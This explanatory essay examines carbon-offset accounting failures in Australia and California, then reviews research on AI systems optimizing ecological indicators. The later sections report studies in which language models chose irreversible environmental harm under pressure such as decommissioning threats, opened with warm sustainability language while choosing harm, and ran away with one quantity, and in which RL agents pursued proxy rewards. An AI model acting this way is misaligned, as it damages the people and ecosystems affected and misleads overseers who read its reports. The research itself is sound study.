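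Developers don't measure the carbon in these trees. They multiply the credited area by an amount per hectare from a government growth model. In average weather, the model's basic formula for growth above ground is:

biomass after *a* years = M × e^(−23.81/a)

M is the maximum woody biomass the site could support under native vegetation. The formula gives about 9% of M after 10 years and 39% after 25. It has no term for the trees actually growing on the site, so an auditor could confirm the boundaries and the arithmetic without learning whether there was any new forest.

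Andrew Macintosh, who directs a centre for environmental markets at the Australian National University (ANU), and his colleagues compared the credits with the government's own satellite data. Their 2024 study covered 182 projects that had received 27.4 million credits by June 2022 for 3.4 million hectares. Almost half of that land already had some tree cover when the projects registered. By 2022, the share with forest had risen by 3.6 percentage points, but the share with sparse trees had fallen by 2.8, so total tree cover rose by only 0.8 points. Tree cover fell or changed negligibly in nearly 80% of the projects, which had received 22.9 million of the credits.

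The number of credits issued can also be used to estimate how much forest there should have been. In these landscapes, land usually reaches the 20% threshold once it holds between 13 and 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. Across the 75 projects that had already received credits for at least 13.2 tonnes per hectare, only 21% of the credited land was forest in 2022, 1.8 percentage points more than when the projects registered.

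The projects may not have caused even the growth that occurred. Tree cover in the credited areas rose and fell along with cover in the three-kilometre strips around them, both before and after registration, probably because of rainfall. Registration had a statistically significant effect on forest cover, of about 0.5% a year, but not on total tree cover.

A follow-up study, *Non-compliance and under-performance in Australian human-induced regeneration projects*, argues that projects also broke the rules. According to ANU's *'Widespread non-compliance and poor performance' in world’s largest nature-based carbon removal projects* (2024), most of the selected land never had forest and is unsuitable for growing it. If so, much of it should not have qualified, and stricter checks could have kept it out. But the method also does not adjust for rainfall, and auditors could not have corrected that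 flaw.

### How the scheme's defenders reply

At a Senate inquiry in October 2026, Dean Smeulders of Australia's Clean Energy Regulator said that "if the trees don't grow, the credits are not issued". He added that a 2022 government review had found the scheme essentially sound and that the regulator had looked into claims about failing projects, according to The Queenslander's *‘Forests on the moon’* (2026). Karen Hussey, who chairs the committee that oversees the crediting methods, said the committee reviewed them regularly. Macintosh told the inquiry that some projects had received credits even though their land could not meet the growth targets.

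The regulator had also commissioned a forest scientist, Cris Brack, to review its regeneration checks. A critique published by ANU (2024) objects that Brack used the highest canopy cover between 2020 and 2022 and gave no figures for how cover had changed over time. That is a serious gap because so much of the land had trees at the start, and a single reading of 25% canopy could describe a new forest or one that hasn't changed in 30 years.

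Other defenders question the satellite data. Moore, O'Reilly-Nugent and colleagues argue in *National-scale datasets systematically underestimate vegetation recovery in Australian carbon farming projects* that the government's dataset misses much of the regrowth. Three of the four list an affiliation with the project developers RegenCo or Climate Friendly, so they have an interest in the answer, but the criticism is plausible. The dataset puts land into three broad classes, so an area that thickened from 6% to 18% crown cover would stay in the "sparse" class. It also identifies that class correctly only about 66% of the time. As with the satellite maps in the REDD+ dispute, such errors could hide part of a real difference between projects and their surroundings.

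Brack also argued that the projects are meant to store carbon over very large areas, in amounts too small for this dataset to detect reliably. This is harder to accept, because the amount of growth credited should be visible. The rules require forest across the whole credited area, and the average project had received credits for 12.9 tonnes per hectare, almost enough for the land to start counting as forest.

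Macintosh and other researchers have since used sharper images. The Point's *Phantom forests and a carbon price that isn’t* (2026) summarizes their November 2026 report on 50 projects. Forest cover rose by six percentage points in the credited areas, but it also rose by half as much on neighbouring land. Five researchers each examined 3,000 squares of imagery by eye and saw a loss, no change or only a slight gain in 84% of cases.

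The new, sharper images showed forest on 37% of the credited land in 2025. The earlier study found a smaller share in its 75 heavily credited projects, so the defenders may have been right that the older data missed some trees, although the samples differ. But the new images still show little more growth on credited land than on neighbouring land. According to The Point, the credits issued imply that forest should cover 100% of the land. That benchmark depends on the growth model and on when each project's modelled growth began, so the comparison with neighbouring land is stronger evidence.

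The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, a think tank. In *‘Invisible forests’*, the Australian Conservation Foundation promotes the new research as exposing a "scam". The measurements don't show that anyone intended to deceive. According to The Point, the researchers conclude that the results are hard to explain without "serious maladministration". That is a charge against the people who run the scheme, and it doesn't require fraud by landholders.

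### How a buffer pool is sized

Even a correctly calculated credit loses its value if the forest burns. California promises that the carbon behind each credit will stay stored for 100 years, and backs the promise with a buffer pool like Verra's. Under the 2015 protocol, each project contributes a percentage of its credits to the pool for each type of risk.

| Risk | Share of a project's credits | Share of all contributions by January 2022 |
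|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2–4% | 19% |
| Disease and insects | 3% | 18% |
| Wind, ice, floods and other natural disasters | 3% | 18% |
| Bankruptcy, excessive logging and change of land use | 1–9% | 44% |

Owners contribute to the buffer pool at the lower rate for wildfire if they actively manage the risk. The same rates apply in upstate New York as in the dry West. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* found no published analysis to justify any of these percentages, and cites interviews suggesting that the designers relied on educated guesses. Programmes outside California have drawn similar criticism. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *An empirical approach to quantifying forest carbon risks* criticizes the way many crediting programmes estimate risk, and reddmonitor's *New research finds that Verra's buffer pool for REDD projects* describes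 research that found Verra's pool much too small.

Fixed percentages are easy to audit. An auditor can confirm that a project contributed the required percentage even if that percentage bears little relation to the risk.

The California study also examined sudden oak death, a disease that kills tanoak. Twenty projects held nearly 14.2 million tons of carbon dioxide in living tanoak. If half of the tanoak died in the 10 projects with relatively cool climates, the buffer pool would lose 4.7 million credits, or 82% of what it had set aside for all diseases and insects over a century. If 80% died across all 20 projects, the loss would be 159% of that amount. These scenarios are not forecasts, but every project is within 50 kilometres of a confirmed infection.

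Tanoak forest in the Southern Cascades holds about 192 tons of carbon per acre, compared with 60 for ponderosa pine. Rules that reward above-average carbon therefore tend to attract projects with plenty of tanoak, and those projects don't have to contribute extra credits to the buffer pool to cover the risk of tanoak disease.

### What wildfire has done to California's pool

By January 2022, when the programme was less than ten years old, fires had burned through six projects. The same study estimated the carbon lost at 5.7 to 6.8 million credits, or 95% to 114% of what the pool had set aside for 100 years of fires.

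The Climate Trust's *California ARB buffer mitigates current wildfire risk to forest carbon projects* concluded, more reassuringly, that the pool could cover losses under the wildfire conditions of the time. The Climate Trust put the losses from three of the fire events at up to 6.8 million tons, more than the 4.3 to 5.5 million in the study. It still considered the pool sufficient because any credit can cover any loss, so it counted the whole pool rather than just the share for fire. It was right that the pool was still solvent. However, credits used for fires are no longer available for drought, disease or bankruptcy, and there is no sign that more credits than necessary have been set aside for those risks.

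Losses have grown since then. The Colville project in Washington State alone reported losing more than 5.5 million tons, close to the study's upper estimate for all four projects that burned in 2020 and 2021. CarbonPlan (2023), a non-profit research group that tracks the programme, put total fire losses at nearly 11 million credits, compared with 6.6 million set aside for fire. *Increasingly active wildfire seasons threaten the sustainability of forest-backed carbon offset programs* (Badgley, 2024) reports that fires burned a record number of enrolled forests in 2024. *This fire season promises to be rough* (Badgley and Koerth, 2025) estimates that fire had consumed nearly 40% of the pool by mid-2025.

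Most of these estimates come from CarbonPlan, where Badgley works, but CARB's own accounts also showed the pool shrinking. CarbonPlan (2024) found that the pool in those accounts fell for two consecutive quarters, by more than 3.4 million credits in the first. The pool held 27,921,063 credits on 2 July 2026, about one for every seven other forest credits in the accounts, according to the latest official count in the California Air Resources Board's *Linked California and Québec Cap-and-Invest Programs Compliance Instrument Report* (2026).

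The balance had been 28.3 million credits the previous September, but this doesn't show that the pool had stabilized. New projects add credits while fires remove them, and each new project also adds forest that the pool must insure. That can include land that has already burned. After the 2021 Bootleg Fire led to the termination of the Klamath East project in Oregon, its owners applied to enrol the forest again, according to CarbonPlan (2024). The rules allow this, and the same trees don't count twice because the pool has already replaced the lost credits, but enrolling the forest again puts fire-prone land back into the pool.

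Slow reporting can also make the balance look too high. Owners have 23 months to submit a verified estimate after discovering a loss. The Lionshead Fire burned the Warm Springs project in Oregon in September 2020, but the estimate of the loss was still not public five years later. Badgley (2025), in *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem*, calculated that including the loss would cut the balance by about 10%. CARB and the registry had told CarbonPlan that the owner reported on time and that the figures were not public for technical reasons. Even if the owner met the deadline, a buyer who checked the balance would have been misled.

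Carbon Pulse's *Tribe formally pulls California-registered forest carbon offset project destroyed by wildfire* (March 2026) reported that tribal leaders had ended the project several years after it burned.

The July 2026 count does not include that month's fires. In *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*, Badgley (2026) expected the Opal Mountain project in Oregon to lose over 500,000 credits, about 2% of the pool. The Colville project was burning again, and Badgley expected it to lose at least as many.

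Some losses are difficult to assign to a cause even after a survey. The buffer pool covers losses from fire but not from logging the owner chose to do. If lightning starts a fire in August and the owner harvests timber as planned that winter, both may fall in the same reporting period, and the basic calculation records only the total change in carbon. An auditor then has to work out how much of the missing carbon was lost to the fire and how much to the harvest.

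### Who writes the rules?

California based its forest rules on a protocol that the Climate Action Reserve, an offset registry, had written for companies that buy offsets voluntarily. CARB kept the Reserve's regional averages in its 2011 and 2014 versions, so the zero for New Mexico's woodland probably came from the Reserve. Borrowing from a registry was practical because few other organizations had written such rules. But a registry needs developers to find its rules workable, and it has less reason to worry about rules that are too generous.

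The voluntary market has a similar problem. Industry leaders expected closer scrutiny even before the scandals over worthless credits, and set up bodies such as the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market to strengthen standards. Transparency International U.S. argues that parties with conflicts of interest, including major oil and gas companies, still have heavy influence over such efforts. These companies want offsets to remain an accepted part of climate policy. That is a good reason to scrutinize the council's decisions, though it doesn't prove that any particular decision was wrong.

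Aronoff (2026), in *Did the Forestry Industry Just Get to Write Its Own Emissions Rules?*, reports on a 2026 dispute over how to account for forestry emissions, including accusations that the industry had captured the process and that working groups had met in secret. Two researchers resigned, which shows that the disagreement was serious, but the claims of capture and secrecy remain allegations. Minutes and successive drafts would be better evidence because they could show who proposed each rule and what changed as a result.

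In 2026, CARB proposed that surveyors' methods for estimating how much carbon remains after a fire should "err on the side of overestimating actual onsite carbon stocks". CARB said this would avoid taking credits out of the buffer pool because of uncertainty. But a higher estimate of the surviving carbon means a smaller recorded loss, so the pool would keep more credits while some of the burned carbon went unreplaced. California publishes comments on its draft rules, and these show an industry group, CFCC, opposing the proposal, which a simple story of industry influence would not predict. CFCC objected that the wording would bias the accounting.

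## What do AI systems do when told to raise an ecosystem indicator?

In forestry programmes, officials choose the sites, developers forecast the losses and auditors check the reports. An AI system told to raise an ecosystem indicator could take over some of this work, but so far researchers have tested this mainly in simulations and on written scenarios.

When an AI system does damage in such a test, the indicator may have left something out, the system may have failed to learn its task, or it may have obeyed a bad instruction. A better indicator would fix only the first problem, so it matters which of these happened.

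### Existing systems mostly give advice

Conservation planners have used optimization software for decades. Marxan, the best-known program, searches for a low-cost set of reserves that meets a target for every species or habitat on the planner's list. Australian officials used it when they rezoned the Great Barrier Reef in 2004. Planners set the targets and can reject the reserves the program proposes.

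Researchers later turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. In 2022, Marcus Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained agents to set quotas for a simulated fishery. The same year, Daniele Silvestro and colleagues introduced CAPTAIN, a system that learns in simulations which areas to protect in order to limit extinctions. They also applied it to data on Madagascar's native trees.

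Some AI systems have guided fieldwork. PAWS predicts where poachers will set snares, and rangers in Uganda and Cambodia have tested it by patrolling places it flagged. Its data are incomplete because rangers find snares only where they look. A system that learned only from those finds could keep sending patrols back to the same places.

In all these cases, a person can overrule the software. In the experiments below, the AI system's choice took effect without human review, but only in a simulation or a fictional scenario.

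### A simulated northern forest

The boreal forests of the far north store an estimated 30–40% of the carbon on land, much of it in permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year. *BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed test of a forest optimizer, simulates a boreal forest that agents manage for carbon, permafrost or a mixture of the two.

The two goals conflict. Dense conifers take up a lot of carbon, but their dark canopies absorb more of the sun's heat. The canopies also catch snow that would otherwise insulate the ground, which lets winter cold reach the soil. Deciduous trees reflect more sunlight when bare, but deep snow collects beneath them and keeps the soil warmer.

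Once a year for 50 years, the agent chooses one of 25 actions, each combining a change in stem density with a target share of conifers. It can add or remove 50 or 100 stems per hectare, or leave the density alone, and it can set the conifer target to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The simulator then runs the year in half-hour steps, tracking heat, water and carbon, with occasional fires and insect outbreaks.

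At the end of each year the agent receives two rewards:

carbon reward = (change in carbon ÷ 2) − penalties

permafrost reward = (cooling − 2.5 × warming) ÷ 40

The simulator measures carbon in kilograms per square metre. Cooling and warming are the year's heat flows out of and into the deep soil, in megajoules per square metre. Both rewards are limited to between −1 and 1. Warming counts 2.5 times as much as cooling because thawed permafrost is often impossible to restore. A year in which 20 megajoules per square metre flow in each direction therefore scores −0.75, even though the ground has gained no heat overall.

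An agent with a mixed goal maximizes a weighted sum of the carbon and permafrost rewards. With equal weights, a gain of 0.4 in the carbon reward offsets a loss of 0.4 in the permafrost reward, so extra wood can make up for thawed ground in the total.

Dsouza and colleagues blocked some crude strategies in advance. The agent loses reward if the trees or soil hold more carbon than is realistic, if density reaches 2,000 stems per hectare, or if an action has no effect, such as thinning an empty stand. One remaining weakness is that the simulator typically counts 70–80% of the carbon in felled trees as still stored in wood products. Since most plantation wood becomes paper and chipboard, an agent could earn reward for carbon that would soon return to the air. Dsouza and colleagues do not report any agent exploiting this.

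### What the forest agents learned

Agents given only the carbon reward raised the density to about 1,280 stems per hectare, while those given only the permafrost reward kept it at 1,000 to 1,020 and favoured deciduous trees. This seems to show clearly that a carbon indicator leads to a different and riskier forest.

However, the permafrost agents barely improved during training. Dsouza and colleagues warn that these agents' low densities may reflect a failure to learn, so the gap of about 270 stems does not show how much denser a carbon-only forest would be than one managed well for permafrost. The carbon agents did learn, and nothing in their reward discouraged them from thawing the ground. Their behavior is evidence about a misspecified goal, although the experiment provides more evidence about the density they chose than about the thaw it caused.

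The permafrost reward was harder to learn because its signal was noisy and delayed. Extra growth raises the carbon reward within a year, but the effect of a planting decision on deep soil depends on several seasons of snow, shade and heat. Planting programmes had a similar problem. Forests take decades to grow, so the programmes reported seedlings every year instead.

Dsouza and colleagues then trained agents to handle many sites and adjust to whatever weight they were given for carbon. The table shows two of these agents at the extremes. PPO Gated uses a standard learning method, while Curriculum PPO also skips some sites during training. Each score is a total over 50 years, and the theoretical maximum is about 50 for either goal.

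| Agent | Instructed goal | Carbon score | Permafrost score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO Gated | Permafrost only | 8.8 | −0.2 |
| PPO Gated | Carbon only | 7.1 | −1.5 |
| Curriculum PPO | Permafrost only | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| Curriculum PPO | Carbon only | 10.0 | 7.3 |

The reinforcement learning agent PPO Gated stored more carbon when its goal was to protect permafrost than when its goal was to store carbon. It had learned to grow dense conifers and hardly responded to the goal. According to Dsouza and colleagues, the carbon signal was steady during training and the permafrost signal was noisy, so the agent learned mostly from carbon. The reward included both goals, so the failure came from weak learning rather than an omission. An official who gave permafrost more weight would have gained almost no extra protection for it.

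The size of the damage is less clear. One summary in the paper gives PPO Gated a permafrost score of about −5, but the detailed averages range from −1.5 to 4.2, depending on the weight. The agent did protect permafrost much worse than Curriculum PPO, but the detailed results don't support a score of −5.

PPO Gated also optimized poorly. Its overall score was 4.7, close to the 4.3 that Dsouza and colleagues got from a fixed rule of keeping 1,000 stems per hectare. Curriculum PPO scored 8.5, and a third learning method scored 1.7. Even the best carbon score was a fifth of the theoretical maximum, so these agents were far from the extremes at which a carbon indicator might become most misleading.

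The experiment also compared formulas for the permafrost reward. When warming and cooling counted equally, the agent allowed about 5 megajoules of warming, compared with about 0.1 when warming counted 2.5 times as much as cooling. If those rounded figures are right, changing this one weight greatly reduced ground warming. But they are hard to reconcile with PPO Gated's poor permafrost scores, because that agent was trained with the formula that gave warming more weight.

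### Did the best agent just get easier sites?

Before each training run on a new site, Curriculum PPO scores the site with a small neural network, and the agent trains on it only if the score is above a threshold. The threshold falls when the agent does better on the chosen sites than on the skipped ones, and rises when it does worse.

The accepted sites were mostly north of 60 degrees latitude, where the potential warming of the soil was about 0.5 megajoules. The rejected sites were farther south, where it was about 8 megajoules. The agent therefore trained mainly where permafrost was relatively safe.

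It is uncertain whether Curriculum PPO could then manage the difficult sites. Dsouza and colleagues tested every agent on 100 randomly generated episodes for each weight, so the tests should have included sites like those it had skipped. But they do not say whether they turned off the site filter during testing. If Curriculum PPO could still skip sites, its test was easier than the other agents' tests.

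With carbon as its only goal, Curriculum PPO still scored 7.3 for permafrost, almost as much as when permafrost was its only goal. It may have found a way of managing forests that suits both goals, or the sites themselves may have made high permafrost scores easy to reach. Dsouza and colleagues credit the agent's mixed species and moderate density, which they say allow longer growing seasons and so more shade and cooling. In their simulator, however, the length of the growing season varies at random from site to site. Its correlation of 0.65 with the permafrost reward is therefore better evidence that some sites are easier than that the agent managed them well. Dsouza and colleagues also found that the site largely determined how high the permafrost score could go, whatever the agent did.

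The scoring network's tendency to favor northern sites may also be partly luck, because its weights are random and never trained. Dsouza and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind for this comparison, and their error margins measure variation between test episodes, not between training runs. A full training run costs about a dollar in cloud computing, so it would be cheap to repeat the experiment with a hundred different random networks.

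Avoiding difficult sites can be good policy, for example if planting trees in the southern part of the region would thaw the ground. But an average from the chosen sites would show little about the agent's skill, just as high carbon in California's offset forests showed little about what their owners had changed.

Dsouza and colleagues describe BoreaRL as a research tool that would need calibration against field data before use in managing a real forest. They also propose adding timber income and biodiversity to the rewards, but PPO Gated's results suggest that the slowest and noisiest of these rewards might still have little influence on what an agent learns.

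### Language models under pressure

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give advice without first training on thousands of simulated forests because they already have general knowledge about ecosystems. They have usually also been trained to avoid harmful answers. *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tested whether that training still works when someone pushes for results.

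Northen and Wang's scenarios describe an operational decision with at least one option that benefits everyone and at least one that does irreversible harm for a short-term gain. They presented 40 scenarios at each of six levels of pressure and counted how often the model chose the harmful option in the 22 that involved irreversible harm. They mainly used Qwen3-30B, a freely available chat model. They call it "untrained", meaning only that they had not trained it further.

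The table shows the share of irreversible choices in which the model chose harm. For the quick answers, the model had to answer within 16 tokens, or about a dozen words. The last column shows quick answers from the same model after the lightest version of the additional training.

| Pressure | Quick answer | Free-text answer | Quick answer after light training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18% | 0% |
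| A performance target | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| One metric as the sole objective | 9% | 27% | 0% |
| Threat of decommissioning | 14% | 41% | 0% |
| Instruction to ignore side effects | 64% | 68% | 0% |
| Maximum pressure | 77% | 91% | 5% |

The sole-metric condition is the closest of these to an ecological optimizer's usual instructions. In quick answers, it led to harm in only two of 22 cases. The largest increase, from three cases to 14, came with the instruction to ignore side effects. Most of the harm in quick answers therefore seems to come from the model following a bad instruction, rather than acting on its own because a metric was incomplete.

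The results are less reassuring when the model could explain itself in free text. It chose harm in six of 22 cases with a sole metric and in four with no pressure. A model advising a land manager would normally write out its reasoning, so this condition is more realistic. It is also less reliable, because many answers ran past the 128-token limit before reaching a decision, and the researchers had to force a choice for about half of the items.

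With so few scenarios, all these rates are rough. Two harmful choices out of 22 would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 29%. The difference between 9% and 14% is a single choice, so the threat of decommissioning may have had no effect on quick answers.

The pressure also came from business targets such as quotas, and no instruction told the model to maximize stored carbon or a biodiversity index. A model might resist a production quota because it obviously conflicts with nature, but fail to detect the same conflict when the target sounds green. Northen and Wang's study can't show whether this happens, so it would be worth repeating with carbon or forest area as the metric.

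In another test, Northen and Wang instructed the model to begin every answer with warm language about sustainability but to base its choice on the short-term business figure. The model chose harm in 91% of cases without any further pressure, and in all of them by the time the threat of decommissioning was added. It was again following instructions, but anyone who read only its opening sentences would have thought it cared a good deal about nature.

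The additional training used a small collection of documents, including 198 evaluations of World Bank projects rewritten as stories about decisions. The lightest version cut harmful choices under maximum pressure from 17 to one. The model still went ahead in all 16 test cases where acting was right, such as controlling crop pests, so it was not simply refusing everything.

The heaviest version of the training worked less well, with seven harmful choices. Northen and Wang treat this as an important result, but the gap between the lightest and heaviest versions was 0.082, and they found that changing the software library alone moved the original model's overall score by 0.054. They compared the versions using the same software, which helps, but they ran each test only once.

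### Differences between deployed models

Northen and Wang also tested 21 commercial models. Each model's overall score is its average rate of harmful choices across the six levels, with the lowest and highest levels given half weight. Scores range from 0, for a model that never chose the harmful option, to 1, for a model that always did.

The scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.927. Seven models scored 0.232 or less, and two of them, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, never chose harm. The model that scored 0.927 must have chosen harm in more than 60% of cases even under the mild pressure of a performance target, so an explicit instruction to ignore side effects can't be the main explanation for its harmful choices.

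In this part of the study, models could reason at any length before giving a final choice. Two models that had scored zero in quick answers scored 0.173 and 0.136 when they could reason first. Because of this change in method, the scores here are not directly comparable with the percentages in the table.

Several limitations make the results unreliable as a ranking. Northen and Wang tested each model once, on the same 22 irreversible choices at each level. They keep the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the "harmful" option was really worse. AI models wrote the scenarios under human supervision. Claude models helped with much of the project, and two Claude models scored best. Northen and Wang acknowledge that the test may favour Claude models.

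A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the model might reliably protect living things or might fail to under a kind of pressure the test didn't include. Even so, the gap between 0.000 and 0.927 is far larger than the differences that appeared when the software or answer format changed, so the choice of model probably matters a great deal to how an advisory system would behave.

### Losing the balance between two goals

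Managing an ecosystem often means keeping several quantities within a healthy range. A lake can have too many nutrients or too few, and a manager who fixes one problem still has to watch the others. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can do this over a long series of decisions.

Two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each attempted four text-based tasks ten times, with 100 steps per attempt.

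| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Harvest food from a stock that regrows | One model took too much and slowed the regrowth. The other let the stock fill up and then harvested too little. |
| Keep one quantity near a target | Both models mostly succeeded. |
| Keep two quantities near their targets | Both models often pushed one far past its target and neglected the other. |
| Build up two quantities, each with diminishing returns | Both models often put everything into one. A hint about balance helped. |

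The failures usually began after a period of sensible behaviour. In one attempt at the last task, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the two quantities nearly equal after seven steps, at 149 and 151. By step 11 it was putting all ten units into the first quantity, and it kept doing so until the end, when the totals were 1,076 and 154.

In one attempt to hold two quantities near their targets, GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it added to one of them, from 15 units at step 31 to 325 at step 99. By then that quantity was almost 11,000 units above its target, and random changes of a few units per step explain almost none of that excess.

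A misspecified goal can't explain these results, because the rewards fell when a quantity rose too far above its target, and the models saw their reward after every step. The conversation was also well short of the maximum length, so the models could still see their earlier actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models increasingly copied their own recent actions, or fell back on maximizing something when the task became confusing. They did not test either explanation.

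The experiment gives no failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta argue in a longer post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, that averages would hide the pattern, because the failures begin at different steps and don't always favour the same quantity. That is a good reason to publish individual logs, as they did, but they could still have counted how many of the ten attempts failed.

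The project's code page, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, reports results for each model separately. It lists Claude 3.5 Haiku as mostly successful on the last task when the model was told that balance was the most profitable strategy, but as failing when it was told only about diminishing returns. The model apparently didn't infer from diminishing returns that it should balance.

The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* describes the failures as emerging "reliably" after a competent start, but gives no number either. The logs are convincing evidence that two older models sometimes failed this way, but they are weak evidence of how often it happened or what current models would do.

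This kind of failure would at least be easy to notice, because a manager who looked at the figures would see one quantity rising without limit and the other not changing. By contrast, when a plantation programme dried up a stream, its tree count showed no sign of a problem.

### Shared fisheries and unfamiliar rules

An ecosystem usually has more than one user, and each may be trying to raise its own indicator. GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, put several language-model agents in charge of a shared resource, such as a fishing lake. Every month, each agent decided how much to catch and could discuss it with the others. The fish left in the lake then reproduced.

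Most models emptied the lake. Even the best model sustained the shared resources in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody behaved as they did. Each agent needed fish in later months too, so emptying the lake reduced its own catch. The failures therefore came largely from poor foresight and cooperation, and the prompt helped because it supplied a reasoning step many agents had missed.

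Newer tests include the same problem in wider sets of questions. In their public evaluation, Northen and Wang ask models about sustainable harvests and shared resources in neutral, economic language. They use this language because a model may have learned to give protective answers whenever a question mentions nature, but answer differently when given only the arithmetic. They do not report separate results for these questions.

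The agents in GovSim were told how the fish reproduced, but real managers often don't know such rules. For example, a biodiversity index might give no points to a soil fungus, even though the trees that earn points depend on it. An agent would then have to learn the fungus's value from what happened after it disappeared.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of discovery with 20 text-based games. Players have to work out hidden and often counterintuitive rules by trying actions and observing the results. In an office game, for instance, players get promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch rather than for working hard. Each agent played a game five or ten times in a row and could use what it learned in earlier rounds.

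The best agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and averaged 61.0 on a scale common to all the games. GPT-5 Mini averaged 22.3 with the same supporting software. The top human player averaged 53.5 but reached a higher peak than the best agent, 84.3 compared with 80.1. People tried more varied strategies and recovered more often from setbacks, while agents tended to repeat a strategy once it had partly worked.

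Some agents learned a rule but couldn't plan with it. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, but filled them without planning ahead and left a later guest with nowhere safe to stay. In a game about making gems, another agent saw one combination fail and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. A forester would make a similar mistake by giving up on every native species after one failed planting.

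The model Kimi K3 also did better with the full record of earlier rounds than with any method that condensed the record into lessons. A mistaken lesson stayed in the notes and affected later rounds, whereas an agent with the full record could go back and find the error. An agent that managed a forest from yearly summaries might have the same problem, since a summary would probably keep the indicator and omit the observations that could show the indicator was wrong.

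As in BioBlue, these are mostly failures of learning and planning, because the final score measured exactly what the designers wanted. The large gap between GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that such failures become less common as models improve. The agents also had several complete rounds to learn from, but a forest manager can't restart a forest after cutting down the wrong trees.

Better learning would not have given BoreaRL's carbon-only agents an incentive to protect permafrost. A more capable agent with the same reward would probably have stored more carbon, and thaw would have affected its choices only if it eventually reduced the agent's carbon score.

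## Which of these failures would an AI optimizer repeat?

Some forestry failures came from late budgets, insecure land rights or a shortage of staff, which an AI system might not face. Others came from the indicator itself, or from how people checked it and paid for it, and an ecological optimizer working under the same conditions could fail in the same way. The table lists five patterns of failure and whether an optimizer would repeat each one.

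| Pattern | What caused it in forestry | Would an AI optimizer repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting inputs | Forests take decades to grow, but sponsors wanted results every year | Only if its designers reward an input, which slow outcomes tempt them to do |
| Omitting side effects | The target left out things that competed with it for land | Yes, unless those things happen to improve along with the indicator |
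| Selecting favourable errors | Developers could choose among several uncertain estimates | Yes, and the error grows as the system compares more options |
| Depending on weak checks | Auditors checked compliance with rules, and nobody could observe the counterfactual | Probably, if its training depends on passing the check |
| Being paid before the outcome is known | Payments relied on forecasts or on early results | Yes during training, because training can't wait for a forest to grow |

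### Counting inputs

Planting programmes had to publish annual results. An AI system doesn't, but it needs a reward to learn from, and a reward that arrives after 40 years is little use in training. Designers often deal with this by also rewarding the system for steps that usually lead to the goal, which is called reward shaping.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an agent can do when it values a means as an end. Its example has three states, which in forestry could be waiting for land, planting it and having a mature forest. Waiting earns no reward, planting earns −1 per step, and reaching the mature forest earns a large reward, say 20. The agent then has to wait again, for 100 steps on average. From the planting state, it can move on to the forest or keep planting.

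Suppose the designer wants to encourage planting and pays 1 for each step spent on it, a twentieth of what the forest is worth.

| What the agent does | True value per step | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Plants once, gets the forest, waits again | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Keeps planting forever | −1 | 1 |

The agent earns almost five times as much by planting forever, which is the worst possible outcome in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly confusing means with ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

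Confusing a step towards a goal with the goal itself is dangerous when the goal is hard to reach frequently and the step is costly but easy to repeat. Tree planting meets both conditions. Ground where seedlings keep dying has room for more every year, so a system rewarded for planting might prefer it to ground where seedlings survive.

A designer could also cause this problem accidentally. Many AI systems learn their reward from people's choices. If forest officers compare pairs of one-year plans, they will probably prefer the plan that puts more healthy seedlings in the ground, because they expect the seedlings to grow into a forest. The standard learning method assumes that they chose the plan for what it delivered within the year. Marklund and colleagues show that, with comparisons this short, the method treats a situation's entire expected future value as an immediate reward. The system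 would then learn that seedlings are the goal.

The proof about severe harm covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real rewards to fit their definition only loosely. Designers can also avoid the problem by rewarding an outcome. BoreaRL rewarded its carbon-only agents for changes in stored carbon, so they would have gained little by planting trees that would die. An AI optimizer would therefore repeat this failure only if its designers rewarded it for an input, such as the number of trees planted, or let it learn that reward from people who valued the input for its results.

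### Omitting side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of a target, such as water or wildlife, must do harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. They make these assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
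- Resources are limited, and lowering any attribute leaves room to raise another.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot's objective rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.
- The robot keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as the limits allow, or keeps raising it forever if there is no highest value.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something in its objective, so the state would not be final.

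This might still be a good trade for the person. The second theorem describes when it is not. For any level of overall wellbeing, however low, the robot will eventually push the person to that level or below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when large enough changes in any direction make the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the usual reason this condition holds. The first extra tonne of carbon may be worth some lost wildlife, but each further tonne brings less benefit while the remaining wildlife becomes more valuable.

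A small example shows how extreme the robot's choice can be. Suppose an owner has 100 hectares to divide between a plantation, which takes up 10 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year, and mixed forest, which takes up 7. With *p* hectares of plantation, the yearly total is:

carbon = 10p + 7(100 − p) = 700 + 3p

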